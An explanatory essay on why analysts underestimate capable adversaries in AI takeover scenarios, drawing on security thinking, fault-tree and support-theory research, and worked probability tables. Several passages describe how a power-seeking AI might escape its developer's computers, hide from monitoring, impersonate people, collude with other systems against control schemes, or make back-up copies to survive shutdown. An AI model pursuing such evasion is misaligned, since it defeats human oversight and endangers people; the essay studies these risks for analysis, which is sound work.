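# How to avoid underestimating a capable adversary when analysing AI takeover scenarios

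## What does it mean to underestimate the adversary in an AI takeover scenario?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting power over humans against their will. Researchers, governments and AI companies discuss how one might happen, often using takeover scenarios, which are sequences of events that start from a world similar to the present one and end with AI systems holding power. "AI takeover" is a narrower term than "AI risk". The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves it for cases where AI systems actively seize power. This excludes cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power, or where automation makes the world so complicated that people can no longer steer it. Bales also distinguishes several meanings of "losing power". AI systems might control what people do, take away their capacity to build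 decent lives, or end humanity's say in how civilisation develops.

Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to scenarios where advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots twelve concrete scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, and sorts them into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A takeover falls under strict loss of control, where the harm is both severe and hard to interrupt.

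Analysts study AI takeover through scenarios because they have no record of past takeovers, as insurers have of house fires, and experiments supply only part of the evidence such a record would give. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and systems' ability to copy themselves to new machines. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence, not a probability. The systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. They also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically.

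A scenario joins such pieces together so that people can see which steps would have to happen and argue about each one. Any single detailed scenario is less likely than the class it belongs to, and people can easily mistake a vivid story for a prediction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept exploratory scenarios if their assumptions are explicit and nobody presents them as established forecasts. Scenarios also help planners. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, argue for developing emergency response protocols, which requires some idea of what the emergency would look like.

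### Wanting power, getting it, and being stopped

Debates about takeover tend to conflate three questions: whether an AI system would want power over humans, whether it could get that power, and whether people would stop it. Here, "want" means that the system makes and carries out plans towards some objective, and that those plans include gaining power. It doesn't imply that the system has feelings.

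Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates the questions by breaking the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. One premise is that some deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways. Another is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. People could stop the first from leading to the second by noticing the attempt and preventing it, which Carlsmith calls correction. A reader can therefore accept that systems will seek power and still reject the claim that they will succeed. Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial".

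Underestimating the adversary is a mistake about whether an AI system that tried to take power could succeed, and whether people would stop it. Whether any system would try is a different question, which arguments about security measures can't settle. The two questions are related, though, because a system that can judge its own chances is less likely to make an attempt it expects to fail, as Carlsmith notes. The attempts people eventually face will therefore not be a random sample of all possible attempts.

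### Obstacles and workarounds

An obstacle is anything the adversary must overcome for the scenario to succeed. Carlsmith lists many that a power-seeking system would face. It would have to hide from monitoring, obtain computing power and money, and break into computers whose defences may by then be much better than those of 2021. It would also need people to do physical work, unless enough automated machinery exists to do it.

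A workaround is a way to reach the same goal by defeating an obstacle, avoiding it, or removing the need to face it. Suppose a guard says nobody can rob his office because it has a fence, a lock on the door and a camera above the lock. A burglar could defeat the lock with a pick, or avoid the camera by coming in over the roof. He could also remove the need to face any of these obstacles by getting hired as the cleaner. The firm would then open the gate for him and give him a key, and the camera footage would show nothing unusual.

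Every item on the guard's list works as he described. His mistake was to check the list only against a burglar who comes from outside at night. By getting hired, the burglar avoids three obstacles at once, but he now has to pass an interview and perhaps a background check, wait some weeks, and leave his name on the payroll.

An AI system without a body can still act in the physical world through people and machines. Some arguments in debates about AI leave this out and conclude that a system with no body cannot act there.

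Sienicki and Sienicki treat a robotic body as one channel of influence among several, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, suggests that an AI system could recruit human allies or bargain with threats. None of this shows that these routes would work. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that experiments in which language models operate software tools do not show that a model could reliably run critical infrastructure. But the disagreement is now about better questions: how much help the system would need, for how long, and whether anyone would notice.

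A workaround search is a deliberate attempt to find ways around a stated obstacle from the adversary's point of view. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an essay that compares AI safety with computer security, warns that without such a search, the defender imagines the attacker looking at the defences and giving up. In one of its examples, a builder puts a 20-character password inside a fortress, on a machine whose program provably gives only two answers to a guess, "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer compares this to a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert, which an attacker will simply walk around. The program checks a guess one character at a time and stops at the first error, so a guess with the correct first letter takes very slightly longer to reject. An attacker who times enough rejections can learn the whole password one letter at a time.

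If the password used only the 26 lower-case letters, an attacker guessing blindly would have 26²⁰ possibilities to try, about 2 × 10²⁸. An attacker using the timing method has at most 26 × 20 = 520 combinations of letter and position to test, though they must repeat each test many times to separate the signal from the noise. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the content of the answers, not their timing.

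Arbital compares security engineering with bridge engineering. A bridge engineer has to find one design that stays up, while a security engineer has to find a design against which *every* attack fails. Surviving all the attacks so far is only probabilistic evidence that a design meets that standard. Similarly, the claim that no AI system could take over covers every possible route to takeover, so a single workable route refutes it.

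"Every attack" needs a limit, however, or the defender must answer for attacks that no real opponent could find or carry out. The essay counts only attacks that the opponent could actually think of. An adversary specification sets such a limit by stating in writing the goals, abilities, resources, knowledge and time the adversary is assumed to have. For example, a burglar with a clean record and two months to spare can take the cleaning job, but one with a well-known face and one free evening cannot. Underestimating the adversary therefore means judging the obstacles against fewer or weaker moves than the specified adversary could find and carry out.

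### Hazards and adversaries

Methods built for natural hazards can go badly wrong when analysts apply them to adversaries, because adversaries respond to defences and natural hazards don't. Raising a levee doesn't change how likely the river is to rise, but a burglar who sees a new lock on the door may try the window.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses several cases to criticise a formula from engineering that US officials and others had applied to terrorism. The formula defines risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times the consequences. In the paper's main example, an attacker can attempt plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance, but not both. A successful attack kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. The defender can spend the whole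 budget on one plan, which cuts that plan's toll to 100,000, or prepare for both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000. A conventional analyst would predict that the attacker will choose B and recommend spending everything on B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and uses it. With probability 0.4 he learns that it won't, and switches to A. Defending only B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000, so the conventional recommendation is now worse. The attacker's overall chance of success also rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. This increase comes entirely from his being able to check B first and switch to A, since neither plan became easier and no defence got weaker.

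The lesson about spreading defences holds beyond this example. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved a family of such allocation problems mathematically. In their models, the best policy against chance is to concentrate resources on the priority sites where they do the most good, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread them to reduce the damage at whichever site is most vulnerable.

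The probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs also depends on the attacker's patience, so an analyst cannot work it out from the defences alone. Suppose an attacker strikes only when his chance of success is at least *p*. A patient attacker sets *p* high, so he waits longer and succeeds more often when he strikes. Carlsmith describes how an AI system with long-term objectives might similarly behave well long after deployment, because seeking power openly is not yet worth the risk of detection. If so, a run of clumsy attempts that people easily stopped would be weak evidence about the attempt a patient system would eventually make.

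AI is unusual among technologies in raising this issue. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise notes that other technologies do not resist efforts to limit their effects. Carlsmith thinks pathogens and computer viruses come closer, because they have been optimised to replicate, but that they lack the planning and intelligence he has in mind.

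Not every AI danger is adversarial. A commenter on the Arbital essay accepts the conservative assumption that a powerful optimiser may optimise very well, but finds it much more speculative to assume that ordinary training may produce a malicious superintelligence. This objection concerns whether a system would seek power, and the adversary framing is only as strong as the case that one might. People could also lose control without any system resisting them. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, where systems work against human oversight and a workaround search is useful, from passive loss of control, where people hand over decisions to systems under competitive pressure or out of trust until they can no longer supervise them.

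An adversary's responsiveness can also help the defender because, unlike an earthquake, an adversary can be deterred. In one version of Brown and Cox's example, the attacker can research both plans, and he calls off the attack when he finds that neither would work.

People who deal with thinking opponents have developed several kinds of exercise for seeing things from the opponent's side. A red team is a group told to think or act as the adversary, or to attack a plan or a judgement. The guard's red team might be three colleagues asked how they would rob the place. In a wargame, people make decisions for opposing sides, and each side's moves affect the other's. If the burglar's player applies for the cleaning job, the guard's player can start checking references. In adversary emulation, a team tests a real system's defences using the methods of a specified opponent. A team member would actually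 apply for the cleaning job to see whether the firm hands over a key.

### Why the list is still necessary

All of these exercises need a list of obstacles, because analysts can't look for a way round an obstacle that nobody has identified. A takeover scenario without obstacles is only an assertion that takeover happens. Sienicki and Sienicki argue for dividing a path to catastrophe into steps and requiring separate evidence for each, because proof that an AI system could cause serious harm is not proof that the harm would spread, that intervention would fail, or that people could never recover. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that path, but the effect on overall risk depends on the other paths, so analysts have to examine those too.

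An obstacle may be worth having even when there is a known way around it. According to Arbital, good computer security can force a major government to pay someone to break into a person's apartment to read their files. The files are still not perfectly safe, but a break-in is slower and more expensive, and a neighbour might see it. The cleaner's route into the office has the same drawbacks for the burglar.

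Analysts can also overestimate the adversary. Carlsmith warns against ruling out too confidently what very capable systems might do, but also against assuming that they have every physically possible form of competence. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, he observes that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the systems in question could take over very easily, by a wide variety of paths. An analyst who starts from that assumption has no reason to study any particular obstacle, having already assumed that the adversary can overcome them all.

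## Why do analysts list obstacles and stop before looking for workarounds?

Analysts may know the obstacles very well and still miss the workarounds. The guard in the burglary example knows his fence, lock and camera better than any burglar does, but he doesn't think of the cleaning job. This happens partly because of how people imagine an opponent, and partly because of how they judge the likelihood of possibilities nobody has mentioned. The evidence for the second cause is much stronger, but nearly all of it comes from studies of faulty cars, hospital patients and lost hunters, which don't involve an adversary.

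### Picturing an attacker who gives up

Analysts stop at the obstacles because they fail to take the adversary's perspective, according to the essay on Arbital. Its example is a programmer who ignores the standard advice against inventing your own encryption. He chooses a secret key and combines it with the message byte by byte, using an operation called XOR and repeating the key whenever it runs out. The result looks like random noise, and he imagines an attacker looking at it and giving up.

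A persistent attacker can break this code by guessing how the message begins. XOR reverses itself, so combining the scrambled text with the original message gives back the key. If the key is eight characters long and the attacker correctly guesses that the message starts with "Dear Sir", which is eight characters with the space, he has the whole key and can read everything else. The programmer could have found this himself, but he never searched the way someone would who badly wanted to break the code.

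In a parallel case from AI safety, according to the Arbital essay, people who propose to control AI systems by setting several of them against each other don't think to ask how the systems might cooperate to defeat the scheme. The essay has no data on how often people make this mistake. There may also be no workaround to find, however long an analyst looks, and experiments on "role-thinking" suggest that telling people to imagine themselves as the opponent does little to improve their forecasts.

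The programmer lacked what cryptographers and security engineers call the security mindset. Schneier, a cryptographer, illustrates it in *The Security Mindset* with SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. He argues that this kind of thinking doesn't come naturally to engineers, whose job is to think about how to make things work. In a passage that Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* quotes, he also speculates that it is far easier to teach someone cryptography or safecracking than this mindset. This is only a practitioner's impression, but if it is right, an expert on AI or power grids may still be poor at finding ways around the obstacles in their own field.

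Analysts sometimes notice a gap and dismiss it as harmless. Arbital repeats the story of companies that sent email from a made-up address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, presumably thinking it didn't matter where replies went. Someone then registered the domain and began receiving the companies' bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

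Analysts can also search sincerely for a workaround, find none, and conclude too readily that none exists. Schneier writes in *Schneier's Law*, "Anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break." His point is that people take their failure to break a system as evidence that nobody can. Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a scheme at college that he believed would defeat the best-equipped intelligence agencies. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise.

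A failed search is some evidence, but its strength depends on the searcher's skill. Suppose half of all new ciphers have a serious flaw. If an expert who would find nine flaws out of ten examines one and finds nothing, the chance that it is flawed falls from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If a beginner who would find only one flaw in ten finds nothing, it falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%. This is why Schneier wants to know what designers have broken before believing that their own systems are secure. Analysts of AI takeover have no comparable record, so it is hard to say how strong the evidence from their failed searches is.

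### Routes missing from the list

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An analyst can allow for such things by adding an "everything else" branch for routes that nobody has listed, but people give this branch too little probability.

The classic evidence is an experiment that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design and results. The researchers gave students a fault tree for a car that won't start (a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes). The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches.

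Other students saw a pruned tree with three of the six main branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the share students gave that branch should have risen to include them. The researchers calculated how large it should have been from the answers of the 93 students who saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" only 7.8%. They later repeated the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

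| Who judged, and which branches were missing | Share "all other problems" should have had | Share it received |
|---|---|---|
| 29 students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students; battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This second result is more worrying for AI takeover, because it suggests that a short list of routes can make takeover as a whole seem less likely.

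Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, but by their figures the mechanics did a little better than that. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6.0%. Against that baseline, the 16 who saw the pruned tree made about 41% of the necessary increase, compared with about 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. The groups were small, but expertise clearly didn't remove the error. Richards Heuer retells the mechanics' experiment for intelligence analysts in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

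The experiment shows that people's estimates depended on what the diagram displayed. The results don't establish which estimates were closer to the truth, because the experiment compared them with each other and not with repair records.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that trust in a fault tree explained none of the error in people's estimates of the causes it left out. The study varied the credibility of the tree's cover story, since people could reasonably assume that a tree drawn by someone competent includes the main causes. It identified availability as a broad threat to such estimates, because people tend to judge things as likelier when they can easily recall or imagine them. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belonged to added to the problem.

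Availability is a particular problem for events with no precedent. Slovic and colleagues cite research in which people living on flood plains seemed to treat their worst recent flood as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, so analysts can recall few routes to one, and those they do recall may come from films.

If the trouble is that causes don't come to mind, an obvious remedy is to have people generate more of them. A 1988 study had managers extend the fault tree this way. Russo and Kolzow's results suggest this can only help so much, because thinking of more causes wouldn't settle which branch an ambiguous cause belongs to.

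Omissions may matter more when there is an opponent, although the fault-tree experiments didn't test this. A car doesn't respond to anyone's plans, so a mechanic's list that omits a fault causing 5% of breakdowns will miss only that 5%. But if a guard's list omits a way in and a burglar knows about it, he may use it every time.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results. In ordinary probability theory, two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. In support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions, called hypotheses, so a change of wording can change the answer. Each hypothesis A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that the person sees for it. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is

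P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, use homicide as an example. Every homicide is by either an acquaintance or a stranger, so "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger" cover the same deaths. But the longer description usually gets more support, and judging the two kinds separately and adding the results gives more again:

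s(homicide) ≤ s(acquaintance or stranger) ≤ s(acquaintance) + s(stranger).

Psychologists call splitting a description like this "unpacking". It may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make them pay more attention to ones they already had in mind. People usually judge a hypothesis more probable when it is unpacked and less probable when its rival is.

A list of obstacles spells out only one side. "People stop the system" becomes "monitoring catches it, or it runs out of money, or someone cuts the power", while "the system finds a way round" remains a single vague phrase. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an analyst starts with a support of 3 for "people stop the system" and 1 for "the system finds a way round", so the judged chance of success is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. If listing obstacles doubles the support for "people stop the system", the chance falls to 1 / (1 + 6),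 or about 14%. Some of that fall may be justified if the list reminded the analyst of a real obstacle, but the fall would occur even if the analyst already knew about every item.

Doctors show the same pattern. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors a description of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two more conditions. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. The long-list group also put gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% in the short-list group.

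The wording affected decisions as well as estimates. In another of their tests, 148 medical students read about a patient with a fever and headache. 20% recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four others.

Koehler and colleagues propose that the stronger the evidence for a hypothesis, the less people unpack its alternative into specific possibilities. In one experiment, 115 people read about a course a student had taken and judged, one at a time, the chances that the student was majoring in each of four social sciences. The four answers should have added up to 100%, but the total was higher for all but seven people. The excess was larger for courses that fitted all four subjects well, such as statistics, than for courses that fitted none of them, such as modern physics. If this carries over to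 security, people will look least carefully for ways round the obstacles they find most convincing.

### A test on search planners

*Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) applies support theory to searches for missing people. When someone goes missing in a forest, planners draw a search area, divide it into segments and give each segment a probability. They also give some probability to the "rest of the world", which is their residual branch. Hill reports that searches most often drag on because the person had left the search area and the planners were too slow to extend it. The US Coast Guard has a similar problem at sea, known as "scenario lock".

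Hill recruited 32 men with search-planning experience at a conference and showed them a map for a fictional case of a missing hunter. They all first estimated the chances that the hunter was inside and outside the search area. Half then judged five segments inside the area, while the other half judged five ways he could have left it. Finally, everyone repeated the first estimate.

Planners who had considered the five ways out raised their average estimate that the hunter had left from 19% to 22%, while those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners showed the effect. Experience didn't seem to prevent the effect, since 8 of the 16 more experienced planners showed it, compared with 3 of the 16 less experienced ones, though this difference could easily be chance.

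The separate estimates moved much further than the overall ones. On average, planners put the chance that the hunter had left at 19%, then gave the five ways out separate estimates that totalled 72%. So people can judge each route generously and still barely change their overall view. Likewise, an analyst who lists several workarounds for an obstacle may stay almost as confident that the obstacle will hold.

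The hunter was fictional, so nobody can say which estimates were better. He also wasn't trying to evade the searchers.

### Mirror-imaging and motivated stopping

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that the people you are studying think like you. The encyclopedia article *Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis* calls it the most common of the traps rooted in an analyst's personality. In a takeover scenario, an analyst might dismiss a plan because it requires ten years of tedious waiting or a risk no sensible person would take. Mirror-imaging can also make the adversary seem more dangerous, if the analyst assumes that an AI system has a human desire for status or revenge.

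The evidence that mirror-imaging causes errors is thin. It comes mostly from reviews of intelligence failures, written by people who already know what happened. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns that hindsight makes such critics overrate how well they would have done and understate the difficulties the analysts faced. A reviewer can nearly always find an assumption that the analyst and the opponent didn't share. To show that it caused the error, the reviewer would also have to check how often analysts made similar assumptions and were right.

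Motivated stopping means ending a search because it has reached a welcome answer. An Arbital essay suggests that people can tell themselves to attack their own design and still avoid the thoughts that would reveal its flaws. Its example is the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that a system rewarded for compressing its sensory data better would do science and make art. Such a system could score far higher by arranging to receive long streams of encrypted zeros, which look like noise, and then the key, which lets it compress them to almost nothing. Perhaps Schmidhuber was reluctant to look for this, but he may equally well not have thought of it, and the essay offers no data to show which explanation is right.

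People also stop early without any such motive. Hill describes Gary Klein's research on fire commanders, who seldom compare options and usually take the first satisfactory one that comes to mind. That makes sense at a fire, where there is little time to decide. An analyst with a month has time to look for workarounds, but may still stop at the first obstacle that seems sufficient to stop the AI.

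Feeling certain is a poor guide to when to stop looking for workarounds. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. In one experiment, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time.

The right remedy depends on why analysts stop. Arbital recommends submitting safety proposals to outside experts, who have less reason to want the proposals to work. This should help if analysts stop because they like the conclusion they have reached. But if they stop because they can't think of anything more, outsiders will help only if they think of different things, and people with the same training may not.

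### Unpacking can also inflate takeover estimates

Support theory gives no reason to think longer lists always make people's judgments more accurate. In the made-up example above, describing several routes to takeover might raise the support for "it succeeds" from 1 to 3. With the obstacles left unlisted, the judged chance of success would rise from 25% to 50%, again without any new evidence. A campaigner can use this effect by listing ten routes, just as a sceptic can by listing ten obstacles.

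Redelmeier and colleagues found inflation of this kind when they asked 52 experienced doctors about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%, and each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. The error largely disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students, the average estimates were 78% for surviving the hospital stay and 21% for dying during it.

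Public debate can have a similar effect. In the 1970s, biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, raised the remote possibility of new organisms escaping from laboratories. Slovic and colleagues quote an account in which the scariest scenarios then got the most publicity and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. They argue that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, regardless of the evidence.

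The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a scenario exercise with political forecasters whose predictions could be checked against events. According to the essay *Mind Wide Open*, imagining more possibilities made them less accurate because they assigned higher probabilities to things that didn't happen. "Foxes", Tetlock's term for flexible thinkers who draw on many ideas, were most prone to this when judging their own speciality. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct underestimation simply by asking open-minded experts to imagine more routes.

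Unpacking a description into particular cases can even lower people's probability estimates. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) compared broad descriptions with versions that named particular cases, such as "England, France, or some other European country" in place of "a European country". Naming typical cases had no effect, and naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. The paper's explanation is that people already think of a category in terms of its typical members, so naming those adds nothing, while naming atypical ones draws attention to unlikely cases. If so, an advocate who illustrates AI takeover with only the most exotic routes may make it seem less likely than giving no examples would.

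Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, instead of comparing one specific diagnosis with a vague "something else". For takeover scenarios, this would mean describing workarounds about as fully as obstacles. Hill considered having search planners start with the ways a person could have left the area, but worried that they would then abandon the area too soon, since searchers often walk past the person they are looking for. He suggested a compromise in which half the planners unpack the search area and the other half unpack the ways out, but wanted studies of whether planners' estimates are accurate before anyone recommended it.

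## How much does a list of obstacles lower the probability of success?

The answer depends mostly on things the list leaves out. Two analysts can agree that an adversary faces four obstacles and that any single attempt at one of them has a 20% chance of working, yet one may put the adversary's overall chance at 0.16% and the other at 13%. They might differ over how many workarounds exist, whether an adversary that passes one obstacle will probably pass the rest, or what happens when an attempt fails.

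An attacker needs only one route that works, so a defender needs at least one obstacle to hold on every route. The other obstacles on a route can fail. If a lock stops a burglar, it doesn't matter that he climbed the fence.

The defender's task is easier if the same obstacle lies on every route. Suppose everything worth stealing is in a safe, and burglars manage to open only 1% of such safes, by any method. Then a robbery has at most a 1% chance of success, however many ways there are into the building. This limit holds only if the 1% includes safes opened by persuading the manager as well as those opened by drilling.

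### Four obstacles and four answers

Suppose an AI system has to get past four obstacles to take power. It must get out of its developer's computers, obtain money, obtain computing power, and find people or machines to do physical work. The figures below are illustrative.

| What the analyst assumes | Chance of passing one obstacle | Chance of passing all four |
|---|---|---|
| One independent attempt at each obstacle | 0.2 | 0.2⁴ = 0.16% |
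| Three independent workarounds for each obstacle | 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 | 0.488⁴ ≈ 5.7% |
| One attempt at each obstacle, with a shared ability behind them all | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9⁴ + 0.8 × 0.025⁴ ≈ 13% |
| Three workarounds for each obstacle, but half of all failures end the campaign | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4² × 0.2 = 0.312 | 0.312⁴ ≈ 0.95% |

An analyst who only lists the obstacles gets 0.16%. This estimate assumes that the adversary tries each obstacle once, in one way, and that passing one is no evidence that it will pass the next. Both assumptions look weak for an AI system. Software can often try again, and one skill may help with several obstacles. Carlsmith notes that skill at hacking would help a system gain computing power, steal money and take control of automated infrastructure.

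Multiplying also assumes that an extra obstacle never helps the adversary. Arbital gives a counterexample from the Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. In 1926 its designers added a "reflector" wheel, which sent each letter back through the other wheels for a second round of scrambling. As a result, the machine never encoded a letter as itself, which codebreakers found extremely useful. Similarly, monitoring software with access to all of a company's computers is an obstacle for an AI system but also a valuable target.

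If the adversary has three workarounds for each obstacle, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or 0.512, so it gets past the obstacle with probability 0.488. Its overall chance rises about 35-fold, from 0.16% to 5.7%, although no workaround is any better than the original attempt. This assumes that the workarounds are independent and that a failed attempt does not harm the adversary's later chances. Three ways of stealing money are not independent if the same bank would freeze the account each time. If the three always succeed or fail together, the overall chance is still 0.16%.

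The 5.7% also depends heavily on the chance assigned to each workaround. If the true chance is 10% instead of 20%, the overall chance is (1 − 0.9³)⁴, or about 0.5%. A twofold error in the chance of each workaround therefore produces a roughly tenfold error in the result. This matters because people often overestimate probabilities when they judge possibilities one at a time.

The third row of the table allows for a shared ability. There is a 20% chance that the adversary is strong and passes each obstacle 90% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and passes each only 2.5% of the time. The overall chance of passing any single obstacle is still 20%, so an analyst who examined them one by one would notice no difference. But an adversary that passes the first obstacle is 90% likely to be strong (0.18 / 0.2). Its chance of passing the second is therefore about 81%, and its chance at each of the last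 two is about 90%. The chance of passing all four is 0.2 × 0.81 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 13%.

The 13% in this version is an average over strong and weak adversaries. A strong one succeeds 66% of the time, and a weak one about once in 2.6 million tries. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that low-risk worlds are likelier than people think, because a product of several probabilities is low if any one of them is low. That fits this example, where four worlds in five are almost perfectly safe. But a planner who doesn't know which world this is should still use the average.

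A single scale from weak to strong is too simple to describe an AI's capabilities. Carlsmith notes that a dangerous system need not outperform humans in every area that matters for gaining power. It might be excellent at hacking and poor at managing people. Overcoming one obstacle would then be weaker evidence that it could overcome the others, which would lower the estimated probability of success. Even so, the estimate depends heavily on how capable the analyst assumes the adversary to be.

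### What failure costs the adversary

In the last row of the table, the adversary gets no further attempts once a failure is noticed. Each attempt at an obstacle works 20% of the time. Half of the failures go unnoticed, so the adversary gets a second attempt with probability 0.4 and a third with probability 0.16. Its total chance of passing the obstacle is 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.032 = 0.312, and its chance of passing all four is 0.95%, about a sixth of what it was when failure carried no risk.

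Detection also limits the value of extra workarounds. With ten workarounds per obstacle and no penalty for failure, the adversary would get past all four obstacles 63% of the time. If detection ends the campaign after half of all failures, its chance of getting past one obstacle can't exceed a third, however many workarounds it has, and its chance of getting past all four can't exceed about 1.2%. An analyst who counts workarounds but ignores the risk of detection can therefore badly overestimate the adversary.

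Carlsmith treats the need for secrecy as a real constraint on a power-seeking AI system. The system might work where there is little monitoring, hide behind a shell company or impersonate people, but large-scale manufacturing or research is hard to hide. He also expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, which would make things harder for other systems too. But exposing a system may not stop it, because it might already have made so many back-up copies that people couldn't destroy them all without shutting down the internet.

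Detection reduces a strong adversary's chance of success much less. Suppose the shared ability from the third row is combined with three workarounds per obstacle. The overall chance of success is then about 20% if failures have no consequences, and about 16% if half of all failures end the campaign. A strong adversary fails only one attempt in ten, so there are few failures to catch. Defenders who rely on catching failed attempts therefore need a reason to believe that the adversary will fail often.

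### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021, Carlsmith multiplied probabilities to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

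Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked its "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events, to assess the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their combined estimates from May 2023.

| Premise, assuming that all those above it are true | 2021 estimate | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
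| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power harmfully are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
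| All six, by multiplication | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Most of these premises are not obstacles for an AI system to overcome. The first three concern what people can and will want to build. The fifth deals most directly with whether a system already seeking power would succeed, and overlooking a workaround would matter most there. Raising that premise's probability to 100% would lift the 2021 result only from 5% to 13%. The same change would multiply the superforecasters' result by twenty, to about 4%. Underestimating the adversary could therefore distort the superforecasters' result by a much larger factor than the 2021 result.

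Carlsmith acknowledged that his 5% estimate was fragile. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. To check whether the number of premises mattered, he tried a version with only three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this was much of a test, because he was used to thinking in terms of six. He also called his estimate a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

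### The multiple-stage fallacy

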